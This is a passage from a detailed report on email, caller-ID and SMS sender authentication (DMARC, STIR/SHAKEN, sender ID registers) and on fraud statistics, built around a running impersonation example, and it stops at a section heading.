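Fewer than 10% of federal domains had a `reject` policy when the order BOD 18-01 came out, according to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018). At the deadline, 851 of 1,144 did, or 74%. The share is 79% without the 64 domains of the Defense Department and three intelligence bodies. None of those domains had a `reject` policy, but the order exempted some of these organizations' systems. Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* gives a lower figure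 of 60.5%. Both 74% and 60.5% are consistent with Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018), which reported that between a quarter and a half of agencies' domains had missed the deadline.

Much of the progress came where it was easiest, on domains that didn't handle email. Valimail's *Half of Federal Agencies On Track With DHS Email Requirement* (2018) found that these made up 63% of the compliant domains. Fortra found that 90% of the domains that still had no record or only monitored were in active use. Together, these figures suggest that a little over half of the domains with active email had reached `reject`, though this estimate is rough because the two companies counted separately.

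It is still a far better result than large companies managed without an order. Earlier in 2018, Valimail found that 93% of Fortune 500 companies couldn't prevent forgeries of their own domains. Those companies had famous brands to protect and money to spend, so the order probably made much of the difference. But many working domains still fell short after a year under the order, which shows that the practical obstacles are real.

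Other governments have tried different methods. *The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) says DMARC adoption is nearly universal on British government domains, where the authorities combined a mandate with a free service for interpreting DMARC reports. The Netherlands requires central government to adopt DMARC or explain publicly why not, and Mellafe puts adoption there above 95%. Chile has no mandate, and he cites an estimate of about 12% for its government domains in 2024. He warns that the figures cover different kinds of domains and use different methods, so they support only a broad conclusion that mandates raise adoption.

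### What a missing pass means in a mixed inbox

Employees receive mail from domains in all of these conditions, so legitimate messages can arrive without a DMARC pass. Forwarding and mailing lists cause additional failures.

How much suspicion a missing pass deserves depends on how often it occurs in fraudulent and honest mail. If $N$ means that a message has no DMARC pass, then

$$\frac{P(\text{fraud} \mid N)}{P(\text{honest} \mid N)} = \frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(N \mid \text{fraud})}{P(N \mid \text{honest})}$$

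Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 10,000 messages in an inbox are fraudulent. Four of them do not pass authentication, and the other six pass because they come from domains that the criminals control and have set up correctly. Suppose also that 5% of the honest messages, or about 500, do not pass. An assistant that labelled every message that did not pass as suspicious would flag about 504 messages, four of them fraudulent, and would miss the Dana Reyes message from mailhost.example.

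The adoption counts cover domains, not messages, so they don't measure what share of honest messages arrives without an authentication pass. A few large senders account for much of the mail in a typical inbox, and the provider rules give them strong reasons to authenticate it. That share may therefore be much lower than the share of domains without a record. It probably also varies a lot between an inbox full of newsletters and one full of invoices from small suppliers.

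Software can learn more from a particular domain's history than from a general rule. If mail from northgate.example has passed for years, a single failure deserves attention. But if a small supplier has never had a DMARC record, the employee can infer almost nothing from the lack of a pass on its latest invoice. Even when a domain's policy is `p=reject`, a message that fails may be genuine, as Dana's message to the mailing list was.

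## What happened when phone networks began to sign caller ID and register text senders?

Suppose the criminal follows the Dana Reyes email with a phone call, and the employee's screen shows Dana's desk number. Forging that number used to be about as easy as forging a display name. In 2019 the US Congress passed a law requiring phone carriers to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing calls to vouch for the calling number. By one vendor's count, about 55% of calls now arrive signed, but some fraudulent calls carry the highest grade a carrier can give. For text messages, Singapore and Australia have instead set up registers of the sender names organisations may use.

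### Why a caller could show any number

The calling side supplies the caller ID. A company's phone system sends its carrier the number to show, and the carriers along the route pass it on. They need the dialled number to connect the call, but they can connect it without checking the number shown.

Callers sometimes have good reasons to show a number other than the one they are calling from. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, gives an example in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules it proposed in May. A business may show its main number when it calls from a line it uses only for outgoing calls. Forgers exploit the same freedom. The number they show may be random digits or may belong to a real person or company that has nothing to do with the call, according to *Tackling scam calls* by the UK regulator Ofcom.

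### One call from signature to screen

Suppose Dana phones a supplier from her desk. Northgate's carrier first grades how much it knows about the customer and the number, from A to C. It then writes a short record, called a PASSporT, that contains the grade, the calling number and the carrier's name. The carrier signs the record with its private key and puts it in the call setup message, along with the location of the matching public key.

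Any carriers in the middle pass the record along with the call. The supplier's carrier then fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the supplier's carrier knows which carrier signed the record and that nobody has changed it since.

The supplier's carrier then feeds the grade into software that also checks for other signs of unwanted calls and determines whether to block the call, label it as spam or let it through. The supplier's staff may therefore see a mark of approval, a warning or just a number. A separate proposal from the FCC (2025) would require carriers that show customers an A-level mark to also show a verified caller name or other verified identity information.

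Northgate signs its own email, but for a phone call the carrier holds the signing key and vouches for its customer. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), which proposes a rival system, points out that STIR/SHAKEN authenticates only the carrier, and that the recipient has to trust the carrier's "word of mouth" for the caller's number.

An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), decides which carriers may sign. A carrier that meets its conditions receives a token, which it presents to one of 11 approved companies to obtain a certificate. The certificates expire, so the carrier has to keep showing that it is authorised. STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) says that many carriers lost or gained authorisation in 2025 after FCC enforcement and other orders.

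### What A, B and C mean

The grade, called an attestation level, depends on whether the carrier put the call onto the internet-based phone network, can identify its customer through a direct relationship, and has verified that the customer is associated with the number. A call that meets all three conditions can get an A. If only the number is unverified, the call gets a B. Carriers must give a C when they have no relationship with the caller, and they may give one whenever a call doesn't qualify for a higher grade.

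| Level | A call that would get it | What the signing carrier knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dana calls from her desk on a number that Northgate got from this carrier | Northgate is the customer and may use the number | Who at Northgate is speaking, and why |
| B | Northgate calls through a second carrier but shows the number it got from the first | Northgate is the customer | Whether Northgate may use the number |
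| C | A call showing Dana's number reaches the US from a foreign carrier | Which carrier handed over the call | Who is calling, and whether they may use the number |

Only an A is a claim that nobody has spoofed the number, but a grade of B or C doesn't imply forgery. In the second row, Dana could be making the call herself, and the call would get a lower grade only because Northgate bought its numbers and its calling service from different companies.

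Even a correct A-level attestation doesn't identify the caller. Anyone who picks up the phone on Dana's desk can place a call that gets the same rating. Similarly, a DMARC pass for northgate.example doesn't identify the person who sent the email.

### The American rollout

Under the TRACED Act, the FCC had to require carriers to use STIR/SHAKEN by June 30, 2021, on the parts of their networks that use the Internet Protocol (IP). The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) lists the exceptions. Carriers with 100,000 or fewer subscriber lines originally had two extra years. The FCC later cut this extension to one year for those without their own network facilities, because it found that they were likely to be a source of illegal robocalls.

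By December 2025, only two hardship extensions remained, one for carriers that can't obtain a token and one for small carriers that place calls by satellite. The token extension was claimed in 105 carriers' filings, or 1.13% of those in the FCC's database. In May 2026, the FCC proposed to repeal one extension and asked whether to repeal the other.

Two other exemptions probably matter more. Companies that resell another carrier's service don't have to sign calls, because they don't control the equipment needed to sign them. The law also exempts older, non-IP networks, which can't carry the signature.

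If Dana's call crosses a single non-IP link, her number gets through but the signature doesn't. A later carrier can sign the call again, but it has no relationship with Northgate, so it can give only a C. An FCC (2025) press release compared the signature to a fingerprint that is "washed off if any part of the call path" uses the older technology.

Small gaps in IP coverage add up when a call passes through several carriers. If each handover between carriers had an independent 90% chance of running over IP (an invented figure), a call with four handovers would keep its signature only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the time, even if every originating carrier signed every call.

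One remedy is to send the signed record separately over the internet, so that the receiving carrier can match it to the call. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains that industry experts designed this method for networks that can't carry the record themselves. In its proposal *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), the FCC suggested that some existing methods were good enough for it to require carriers with non-IP networks to use one. ATIS, the industry group that publishes the SHAKEN standards, objected that standards "are not a proxy for regulations" and that the FCC would need to analyze for itself whether each one was suitable. In May 2026, the FCC still described the exemption for non-IP networks as ongoing.

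The FCC has also tried to get rid of the old networks. In March 2026, it made them easier for carriers to retire and said that federal law would override state rules that force carriers to keep them running (FCC, 2026).

### How many calls arrive signed

The most regular figures come from TransNexus, which sells call-signing software and collects data from hundreds of carriers that use its products. According to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of the calls those carriers received from other carriers were signed, the highest share it had recorded.

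The share rose recently, from an 18-month low of 38.0% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) to 44.9% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026). Changes in TransNexus' customer base could explain some of this movement. The company believes the figures are low because calls lose their signatures on non-IP links.

Signing rates differ greatly between large and small carriers. TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis services to carriers, found that about 85% of the traffic between the seven largest American carriers was signed in mid-2026, compared with around 20% for the others. A call between two customers of large carriers is therefore likely to arrive with its grade, while a call from a business on a small carrier often arrives without one. Email has a similar gap between popular and ordinary domains.

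Some carriers may be losing signatures on purpose. A signature names the carrier that vouched for a call, which helps investigators trace illegal calls, so a carrier that knowingly serves robocallers has a reason to lose it by sending their calls through an old link. TransNexus says in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025) that it suspects "perhaps" some carriers do this. TNS (2025) reports more definitely that robocallers had exploited smaller carriers' old circuits to hide their traffic.

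### Which grades robocalls get

*Robocalls* (2026), citing the FCC, defines a robocall as a call that uses an automatic dialler or a recorded or artificial voice. Some robocalls are legal, such as a school's message about a snow day, so robocall counts don't measure fraud alone.

TransNexus reports the share of calls at each level that are robocalls, but not the share of robocalls that are signed. Its figures allow a rough estimate. If $s_\ell$ is the share of all calls that arrive with level $\ell$, $r_\ell$ is the robocall rate among them, and $r$ is the robocall rate among all calls, then

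$$\text{share of robocalls with level } \ell = \frac{s_\ell \, r_\ell}{r}$$

In August 2026, $r$ was 3.2%.

| Level | Share of all calls | Robocall rate | Estimated share of robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 16.9% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| Unsigned, or no level reported | 52.5% | About 3.5% (estimated) | 56.8% |

By this estimate, at least 43% of robocalls arrived signed, and about 17% were signed at level A. The true share of signed robocalls is probably a little higher, because the three levels add up to only 47.5% of calls and TransNexus doesn't explain the other 7.3 points of its 54.8% total. The estimate also assumes that the 3.2% rate covers both signed and unsigned calls, as TransNexus' wording suggests.

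A-level calls were half as likely as the average call to be robocalls, so an A was some reassurance. A C was a warning, because C-level calls were nearly five times as likely as A-level calls to be robocalls. Unsigned calls (last row) were about as likely to be robocalls as any others, which suggests that a missing signature meant very little.

The meaning of the grades may also change over time. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* reported in 2023 that about a quarter of B-level calls and a third of C-level calls were robocalls, several times the rates in August 2026. The two sets of figures may not use the same method, but software tuned to the 2023 rates could well misjudge C-level calls today.

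Other figures look much worse. The FCC quotes the company Numeracle as saying in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls had an A. It also quotes Numeracle's figure of 93.4% for robocalls from the most prolific robocall signers. The 48% doesn't necessarily conflict with the 17% in the table, because the 48% covers illegal calls and the 17% covers all robocalls, but the FCC doesn't explain how the sample of illegal calls was chosen. In TransNexus' own data, the ten carriers with the highest robocall rates also gave an A to most of the calls they signed in August 2026 (71%).

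### How a fraudulent call gets an A

A criminal can get an A without anyone making a mistake. If the criminal opens an account under a real company's name and obtains a number from the carrier, the call meets the conditions for an A because the carrier knows its customer and has verified the number. The criminal then phones the Northgate employee from that number and claims to be Dana. The signature is accurate, but it covers only the number, not what the caller says. Mail sent from an authenticated lookalike domain has the same weakness.

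Other A grades are wrong because the carrier didn't check. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The FCC found that Lingo had simply relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was associated with the numbers. Lingo's signature gave other carriers reason to trust a claim that Lingo had not verified.

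The structure of the phone business makes it difficult to check callers. Suppose a criminal buys service from a small company, which buys it from a second company, which buys it from a large carrier. The large carrier signs the call but knows only the second company. A similar problem arises when a company gets its numbers from one carrier and places its calls through another, because the carrier handling the calls has no record of who owns the numbers.

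In its May proposal, the FCC gives two explanations for wrong grades that don't fit together well. It says in one paragraph that the primary cause is a lack of specific rules about what carriers must check, and in the next that the main driver is dishonest carriers.

Figures that TNS gave the FCC suggest that both carelessness and dishonesty matter. TNS looked at calls from invalid numbers, which nobody can have the right to use, so an A-level attestation on such a call must be a mistake or a lie. In the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of these calls, and smaller carriers gave one to 57%. Large carriers have little to gain from helping robocallers, so their 8% probably reflects carelessness or confusion. The smaller carriers' 57% could include a lot of dishonesty as well as carelessness.

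The American Bankers Association supplied evidence closer to the Northgate case. It examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. The Bs weren't necessarily mistakes, because a carrier that knows the customer can correctly give a B to a spoofed call without vouching for the number. The FCC's summary of the analysis doesn't separate the two grades.

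Criminals can also avoid signatures with a SIM box, a device that places calls through many mobile SIM cards. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, explains that carriers trust calls that begin and end on their own network and don't sign them. So a gang abroad can load a SIM box with cards from the victim's carrier, and its calls will look like ordinary local ones.

### What the FCC has changed since 2025

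Most of the FCC's recent work on signing is meant to make an A harder to get. One rule took effect on September 18, 2025, according to GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2025). Under the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Effective Date for STIR/SHAKEN Rules* (2025), a carrier may hire another company to do the technical work of signing, but it must choose the level itself and use its own certificate. A carrier can therefore no longer sign bad calls under a contractor's name.

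The May 2026 proposal would write the three levels into federal rules, specify what a carrier must check before giving each one, and require whichever company serves the caller directly to choose the level, even if another carrier signs the call. This last change would deal with the reseller problem if the resellers are honest. The FCC also asked whether carriers should have to let A-level calls through without blocking them or labelling them as spam, a requirement that would make an undeserved A far more valuable to a criminal.

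Carriers have to know more about their customers to give accurate grades, which reduces customers' privacy. A related FCC proposal would have carriers collect every new or renewing customer's name, address, government identification number and a second phone number. In August, *shaken/stir* (Bode, 2026) reported that 16 groups had warned the proposal would dramatically undermine privacy. Bode, a sharp critic of the FCC, also argues that the plan wouldn't stop robocalls. The FCC has asked how to protect some callers' identities, including those of domestic violence shelters, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025).

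The newest rules limit who can get phone numbers. On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access to US numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Internet phone companies, including those that already have permission, will need new certifications to get numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). Better signing can't stop criminals from earning a correct A rating with their own numbers, but these rules could make it harder.

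### Britain's decision not to sign

Canada followed the American approach and required STIR/SHAKEN from November 30, 2021. The UK regulator, Ofcom, accepted in its *CLI authentication update* (2024) that signing could help to stop some spoofed calls, but chose not to go ahead with it "at this time". One reason was that foreign carriers don't have to follow British rules, so calls from abroad that show foreign numbers were unlikely to be fully verified.

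NICC, which develops technical standards for the UK phone industry, had advised against the idea. It told Ofcom that signing was technically feasible but would take a "huge" amount of money and staff, and wouldn't stop most scam calls because so many came from abroad. NICC represents an industry that would have had to pay, so it may have overstated the cost, but foreign calls are a real problem. In the US, about half of investigators' traces of suspected illegal calls in 2020 ended abroad, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. That share has since fallen, although investigators trace only a sample of suspicious calls.

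Ofcom has concentrated on a simpler clue, the point where a call enters the country. If a call arrives over an international link but shows a British number, the receiving British carrier can see the mismatch without the foreign carrier's help. Ofcom's *Improving accuracy CLI data* strengthened the rules on identifying and blocking spoofed calls, partly to stop scammers abroad from appearing to call from the UK.

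Spoofed mobile numbers are harder to block, because a British tourist who phones home from Spain also calls from abroad with a British number. A carrier that blocked all such calls would cut off its own customers. On July 15, 2026, Ofcom updated its guidance in *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), which aims to prevent scammers overseas from spoofing UK mobile numbers.

If Northgate were in Britain, a check at the border could stop a criminal abroad from showing Dana's number. It wouldn't stop a criminal who spoofed the number using a British phone service. A signature might stop that call, if the carrier graded it honestly. Neither method would catch a SIM box, because its calls come from real local numbers.

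Countries can also use both. In October 2025 the FCC asked whether it should ban US numbers on calls from abroad, or give all foreign calls their own area code. An area code would be useful in a way that a grade isn't, because the person answering could see that the call came from abroad.

### Why text messages can join a genuine thread

Companies often send text messages under a name, called a sender ID, instead of a phone number. Australia's postal service, for example, uses "AusPost". Without a register, senders can choose this name much as email senders choose a display name. Most recipients see no other sender information, because the phone has no From address to show beside the name.

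Phones make the problem worse by grouping messages from the same sender into one thread. If a criminal sends a text as "AusPost", the phone can put it directly below real delivery notices from AusPost. iiNet's *Text messages*, a help page from an Australian internet provider, warns customers about this. The result resembles the forged email thread, except that the earlier messages are real and the phone itself adds the fake one. An assistant summarising the thread would have little basis for treating the newest message differently.

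Signing alone wouldn't solve this, because a carrier can't verify a customer's right to a name unless somebody keeps a record of who may use it. Such a record exists for phone numbers because carriers assign them, but Singapore and Australia have had to create one for names.

### Singapore's register

Singapore started a pilot register of text senders in August 2021, according to Baker McKenzie's *Additional measures to safeguard SMS messaging include mandatory sender ID registration* (2022). From January 31, 2023, it required every organisation that sends texts under a name to register. The rule covers both domestic texts and those sent to people in Singapore from abroad, according to Baker McKenzie's *Implementation of the full SSIR regime* (2023).

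Since that date, a text with an unregistered sender name has appeared under the name "Likely-SCAM". The regulator's press release, IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023), compares this to a spam filter and spam folder. The label replaces the forged name, so a fake bank message can no longer join the bank's real thread.

IMDA's *Factsheet on Full SMS Sender ID Registry Regime* describes the label as a transition measure for organisations that needed more time to register, and the law firm Baker McKenzie expected carriers to start blocking texts from unregistered senders later in 2023. But an undated government page, Smart Nation's *SMS Sender ID Registry (SSIR)*, still describes labelling and advises people to be careful with labelled messages. *SMS Rules for Singapore*, by SureSMS, a company that sends texts for businesses, also says the label applies "until further notice". Carriers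 seem not to have switched to blocking, or at least not on the original schedule.

Registered names can also cause disputes. Singapore's registry assigns them first come, first served, subject to its rules, according to SGNIC's *SMS Sender ID Registry*. If two honest companies called Northgate both wanted that name, a customer who saw it would still need to know which one had registered it.

### Australia's register

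The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) completed its rules for a similar register in October 2025, and the register took effect on July 1, 2026. An organisation registers its name through its phone company or message provider. According to ACMA's *Sending text messages with your business or organisation name*, businesses with an Australian Business Number must first have an up-to-date contact email address in the national business register. This requirement links the name to an existing public record of the business.

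Texts from registered senders still appear under the sender's name. Texts with unregistered names appear as "Unverified", and ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026) says that phones group them in a single thread, which may include scams. ACMA's *International message providers* (2025) says that the same label applies to texts from overseas. Courts can order carriers that break the rules to pay penalties of up to A$250,000 per contravention, according to the trade site emailexpert.

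"Unverified" is a more accurate label than Singapore's "Likely-SCAM". A sports club that never registered its name is unverified, but it probably isn't running a scam. "Likely-SCAM" is a stronger warning, but it is unfair to a larger number of honest senders. Recipients can't tell from either label what an unregistered sender's message is about or whether it is true.

Criminals can avoid the Australian register by texting from an ordinary number. 1Stream's *Australia mandatory information SMS Sender ID changes from 1 July 2026*, a notice from a communications company to its customers, explains that the changes don't affect numeric senders. A criminal could text the Northgate employee from a new mobile number and say, "This is Dana, I've lost my phone." A register of organisations' names can't be used to check that claim, because the false name is in the body of the message.

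The shared thread also creates a new risk for software that reads texts. If a dentist and a sports club haven't registered their sender names, their texts can appear in the same thread as a criminal's, all under the name "Unverified". An assistant that assumes each thread has one sender could easily take the criminal's payment request as a follow-up to the dentist's appointment reminder.

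## Did authentication reduce impersonation fraud, and do people use the signals it gives?

Senders authenticate more of their mail than they used to, but the evidence that this reduced fraud is weak. Americans reported losing more money to business email compromise and fake government officials in 2025 than in 2023, even though Gmail tightened its rules for senders in 2024 and large phone carriers have had to sign calls since 2021. Losses might have grown even faster without authentication, so the increase doesn't show that it failed. In experiments, warnings about a sender changed some people's behaviour, but most people carried on as usual when a mark of trust was missing.

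### Business email compromise since 2023

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from victims. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses from business email compromise at just over $3 billion, second only to investment fraud.

| Complaints to the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise, complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
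| Business email compromise, losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Average loss per complaint | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |
| Government impersonation, complaints | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 |
| Government impersonation, losses | $394 million | $406 million | $798 million |
| Phishing and spoofing, complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Losses from all crimes | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion |

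Losses from business email compromise grew by 3% in two years, while losses from all crimes grew by 67%. Better email defences may have held this fraud back, but companies may also have become more careful about payments, or criminals may have found other crimes more profitable. Losses from investment fraud, which seldom depends on forging a company's email address, grew from $4.6 billion to $8.6 billion over the same period.

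Phishing and spoofing complaints fell by 35% in 2024, the year Gmail's rules for bulk senders took effect, and barely changed in 2025. However, the FBI's category also covers phone calls and text messages, which those rules don't affect. IC3 also gives each complaint only one crime type, and extortion complaints rose by about 38,000 in 2024, so some of the fall could reflect a change in the mix of messages or in how IC3 sorted them. The rules had no visible effect on business email compromise, where the number of complaints was almost the same in 2024 as in 2023.

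The FBI's totals also don't separate forged addresses from false display names, lookalike domains and compromised accounts, so they can't show how much of this fraud DMARC could have stopped. The annual report describes two cases where the difference matters. In March 2025, a homebuyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving what the FBI calls a compromised email from a title company. If the email came from the company's real mailbox, it would have passed DMARC. In August, other homebuyers wired over $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their attorneys. DMARC could have helped them only if the criminal had forged the attorneys' actual domain.

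The Missouri case also helped a city government in Oregon recover a payment, though authentication played no part. In April, the city sent over $6 million to the same bank account. The FBI had already asked the receiving bank to freeze that account, so the bank contacted the city's bank to check the instructions, and the city's bank recalled the payment. Across all types of fraud, the FBI's recovery team tried to stop $1.16 billion in 2025 and froze 58% of it. Fast recovery can lower the final loss even when the deception works, which is another reason not to use losses to measure how well people or software identify senders.

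### Where impersonators reach people

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, receives a broader range of reports. In 2025, people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Losses to people posing as businesses rose from $866 million in 2024 to nearly $1 billion, and losses to people posing as government officials rose from $789 million to about $920 million. The FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

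The FTC's figures on contact methods cover all fraud, not just impersonation, and the ranking depends on what one counts. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), text messages were the most common contact method in 2025 among all reports that named one. Among reports of people who actually lost money, the FTC found a very different order:

| How the scam started | Share of 2025 reports with a loss |
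|---|---|
| Website or app | 31% |
| Social media | 28% |
| Phone call | 11% |
| Email | 10% |
| Text message | 7% |

People evidently report many scam texts without having paid anyone. Losses were largest on social media, at $2.1 billion, about eight times the 2020 figure. People reported losing far more on Facebook alone than through email or text messages.

The growth of social media scams probably doesn't mean that authentication drove criminals off email and phones. Over 40% of people who lost money on social media said it began with an order for something they had seen in an ad, and investment scams accounted for more than half of the money lost. Those scams would probably have grown whatever happened to email, because a fake investment adviser doesn't need to forge anyone's address. Some social media scams do involve impersonation, as when a criminal takes over an account and writes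 to the owner's friends, but those messages come from the real account, like the mail from Dana's compromised mailbox.

Texts seem to have overtaken email as scammers' most common contact method between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, the FTC found that email was the most common for the second year running, followed by phone calls and then texts. A year later, texts were first and phone calls third, according to PBS's *As losses from scams surge, Congress asks telecoms to do more*. Criminals may really have shifted toward texting. In November 2025, Google sued a group over Lighthouse, a kit criminals use to run phishing campaigns by text message.

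The FTC's sources also changed, however. Its database gained 70 sources during 2025, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). By that summer, about 40 of its sources were supplying reports of toll scams, in which criminals demand payment, often by text, for an invented road toll. The agency also began collecting reports from courts, which largely involved fake officials and jury duty scams (FTC, *Consumer Sentinel Network News*, autumn 2025). Both changes could raise the counts without any change in crime, while the 2025 government shutdown, when the FTC collected no reports, could lower them. The Better Business Bureau, which runs a separate reporting service, lists phone calls, email and text messages as the most reported contact methods of 2025 (BBB, 2026), so the move to texts may be less clear than the FTC's ranking suggests.

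Most victims don't appear in any of these databases. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of people who experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. The FTC's upper estimate of the true cost of fraud in 2024 is $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported amount. If the share of victims who report rose from 4.8% to 6%, complaints would increase by a quarter even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

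### What the 2024 email rules changed

Google has said that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. The timing fits the new rules, and the figure measures something close to what they require, so it is good evidence that senders complied. It doesn't show how much forgery fell, because the count drops both when Gmail refuses a forged message and when a newsletter's owner sets up DKIM.

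The effect on fraud depends on how many criminals relied on forged addresses and what they did next. Suppose a share $q$ of successful frauds depends on a forged From address, new checks block a share $b$ of those, and a share $m$ of the blocked criminals succeed anyway by another method. Then

$$\text{reduction in fraud} = q \, b \, (1 - m)$$

With invented values of 30%, 50% and 80%, fraud would fall by 3%. Complaints about business email compromise rose by more than 15% in 2025, so an effect of that size would not be visible in the FBI's totals. The Northgate case shows why $m$ could be high, since typing Dana's name and address into a display name is no harder for the criminal than forging her From address.

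Measuring the effect of authentication on fraud would require data on which method each criminal used. Researchers could then compare the number of forged addresses, lookalike domains and false display names before and after a large provider or a group of companies began enforcing DMARC. A drop in forged addresses would show that DMARC worked as intended, but fraud would have decreased only if the total across all three methods also fell.

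### Robocall complaints after call signing

The evidence from phone calls looks more promising at first. The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) counts complaints by fiscal year, ending September 30. Most American carriers had to start signing calls by June 30, 2021, so the fiscal 2021 figures come mainly from before the deadline.

| Fiscal year | Robocall complaints | Live-caller complaints |
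|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,427,949 | 1,100,066 |
| 2022 | 1,844,210 | 889,891 |
| 2023 | 1,157,748 | 730,159 |
| 2024 | 1,099,229 | 764,138 |
| 2025 | 1,601,611 | 802,144 |

Robocall complaints fell by 46% in the first full year after the deadline and by 68% over three years. Complaints to the FCC also fell significantly, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*.

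At the same time, though, carriers improved their blocking software, and regulators went after the companies that carried illegal calls. The FTC, for instance, worked with the FCC and state attorneys general to act against carriers that let scam calls from abroad into the US. It sent more than 30 warning letters, which it says significantly disrupted the scams.

Live calls provide a rough comparison. Carriers sign live and automated calls alike, but complaints about live callers fell by only 31% over the three years. This suggests that measures against bulk calling caused much of the larger drop in robocall complaints. Signing may still have contributed, because robocallers may depend more on forged numbers than live callers do, and blocking software can use a call's signature as one of its clues.

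Complaints fell by half between 2021 and 2025, but the number of robocalls may not have fallen. YouMail, a company that blocks robocalls, estimates that Americans received more than 50 billion of them in 2025, PBS reports. YouMail's estimate for 2021 was about 50 billion. Its totals include legal calls, so illegal ones could have declined without changing the totals much. Complaints may also have fallen because people stopped answering unknown numbers or grew tired of complaining. In 2025 the FTC received about one complaint for every 31,000 robocalls.

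Complaints then rose by 46% in fiscal 2025. People may have become more willing to complain, but the survey evidence for this is too doubtful to rely on. A vendor's article in RCR Wireless cites a survey which found that 43% of people had complained about robocalls, up from 28% two years earlier. An increase of that size could account for the whole rise. But the article also claims that nearly half of all phone customers had complained to the authorities in the past 12 months, which is hard to believe when the FTC received 2.6 million complaints and has 259 million numbers on its registry.

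Robocall complaints are also a poor measure of impersonation. The most common topic in 2025 was debt reduction, with 389,560 complaints, while 152,764 were about imposters. A company can make unwanted calls about debt reduction from its own number, with an accurate signature. The FTC also doesn't verify the complaints.

In its May proposal, the FCC says that the call-signing framework deters illegal spoofing, helps investigators trace calls and supplies information to blocking software. Researchers can't separate these effects by counting complaints. To find out whether signing deterred spoofing, they would need to know how many illegal calls used forged numbers before 2021 and how many do now.

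### How callers adapted

The signing data show callers changing their methods. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, the ten carriers with the highest robocall rates gave an A to 88.1% of the calls they signed. In the previous two months, they had been moving from A to B. Robocalls with a B from these carriers then fell by 83.2% in one month, while those with an A rose by 10% and those with a C by 30%. Blocking software that began treating a B from these carriers as suspicious in November would have been targeting the wrong grade a few weeks later.

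Criminals also broke into systems that already had permission to make calls. TransNexus reports that about 45 investigations in 2025 involved spoofed calls that had A-level attestation and came from a hacked calling platform. This is like sending email from a compromised mailbox, except that the calls still showed false numbers. These cases are far too few to estimate how common the method is.

### Singapore's text messages

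Singapore's regulator, IMDA, reported that scams by text message fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. Registration was still voluntary then, and the "Likely-SCAM" label didn't appear until January 2023, so the full system can't have caused the drop.

The starting point also makes the fall look larger. In December 2021, criminals sent a wave of texts posing as the bank OCBC, and many appeared in the same thread as its real messages. Nearly 800 customers lost a total of S$13.7 million. Text scams would probably have declined from that peak anyway. Singapore's banks also stopped putting links in texts to customers soon after the OCBC scam, which made fake links easier to recognise.

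Even so, the register probably did some good, because it blocks the method the OCBC criminals used, which was to send texts as "OCBC". But in 2023, the year the full register began, Singapore's police recorded 46,563 scams of all kinds, up from 31,728 in 2022, so criminals found plenty of other ways to reach people.

### Warnings about email senders

Software can reject a forged email without the recipient's help, but when it delivers a doubtful message, the recipient has to notice and understand whatever the mail program displays. Hu and Wang (2018), in *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, sent forged messages to accounts at 35 popular email providers and found that most providers could detect forgeries but still let some into the inbox. Only nine of the 35 displayed any warning on a message they couldn't verify.

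In a phishing test with 488 people, some saw a warning on the email. Among those who opened it, 48.9% of people without the warning clicked the link, and 37.2% of those with the warning still clicked. The warning reduced the click rate by about a quarter, which is useful for such a simple measure.

At Northgate, this kind of warning would appear on a forgery of Dana's real address, if the server delivered it, but not on the original Dana Reyes message, which passes every check as mailhost.example. A warning that her name doesn't match the outside address might work about as well as Hu and Wang's, but they didn't test one. People may also pay less attention to a warning they see every day on honest mail than to one they see once in a study.

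### Caller ID as something people believe

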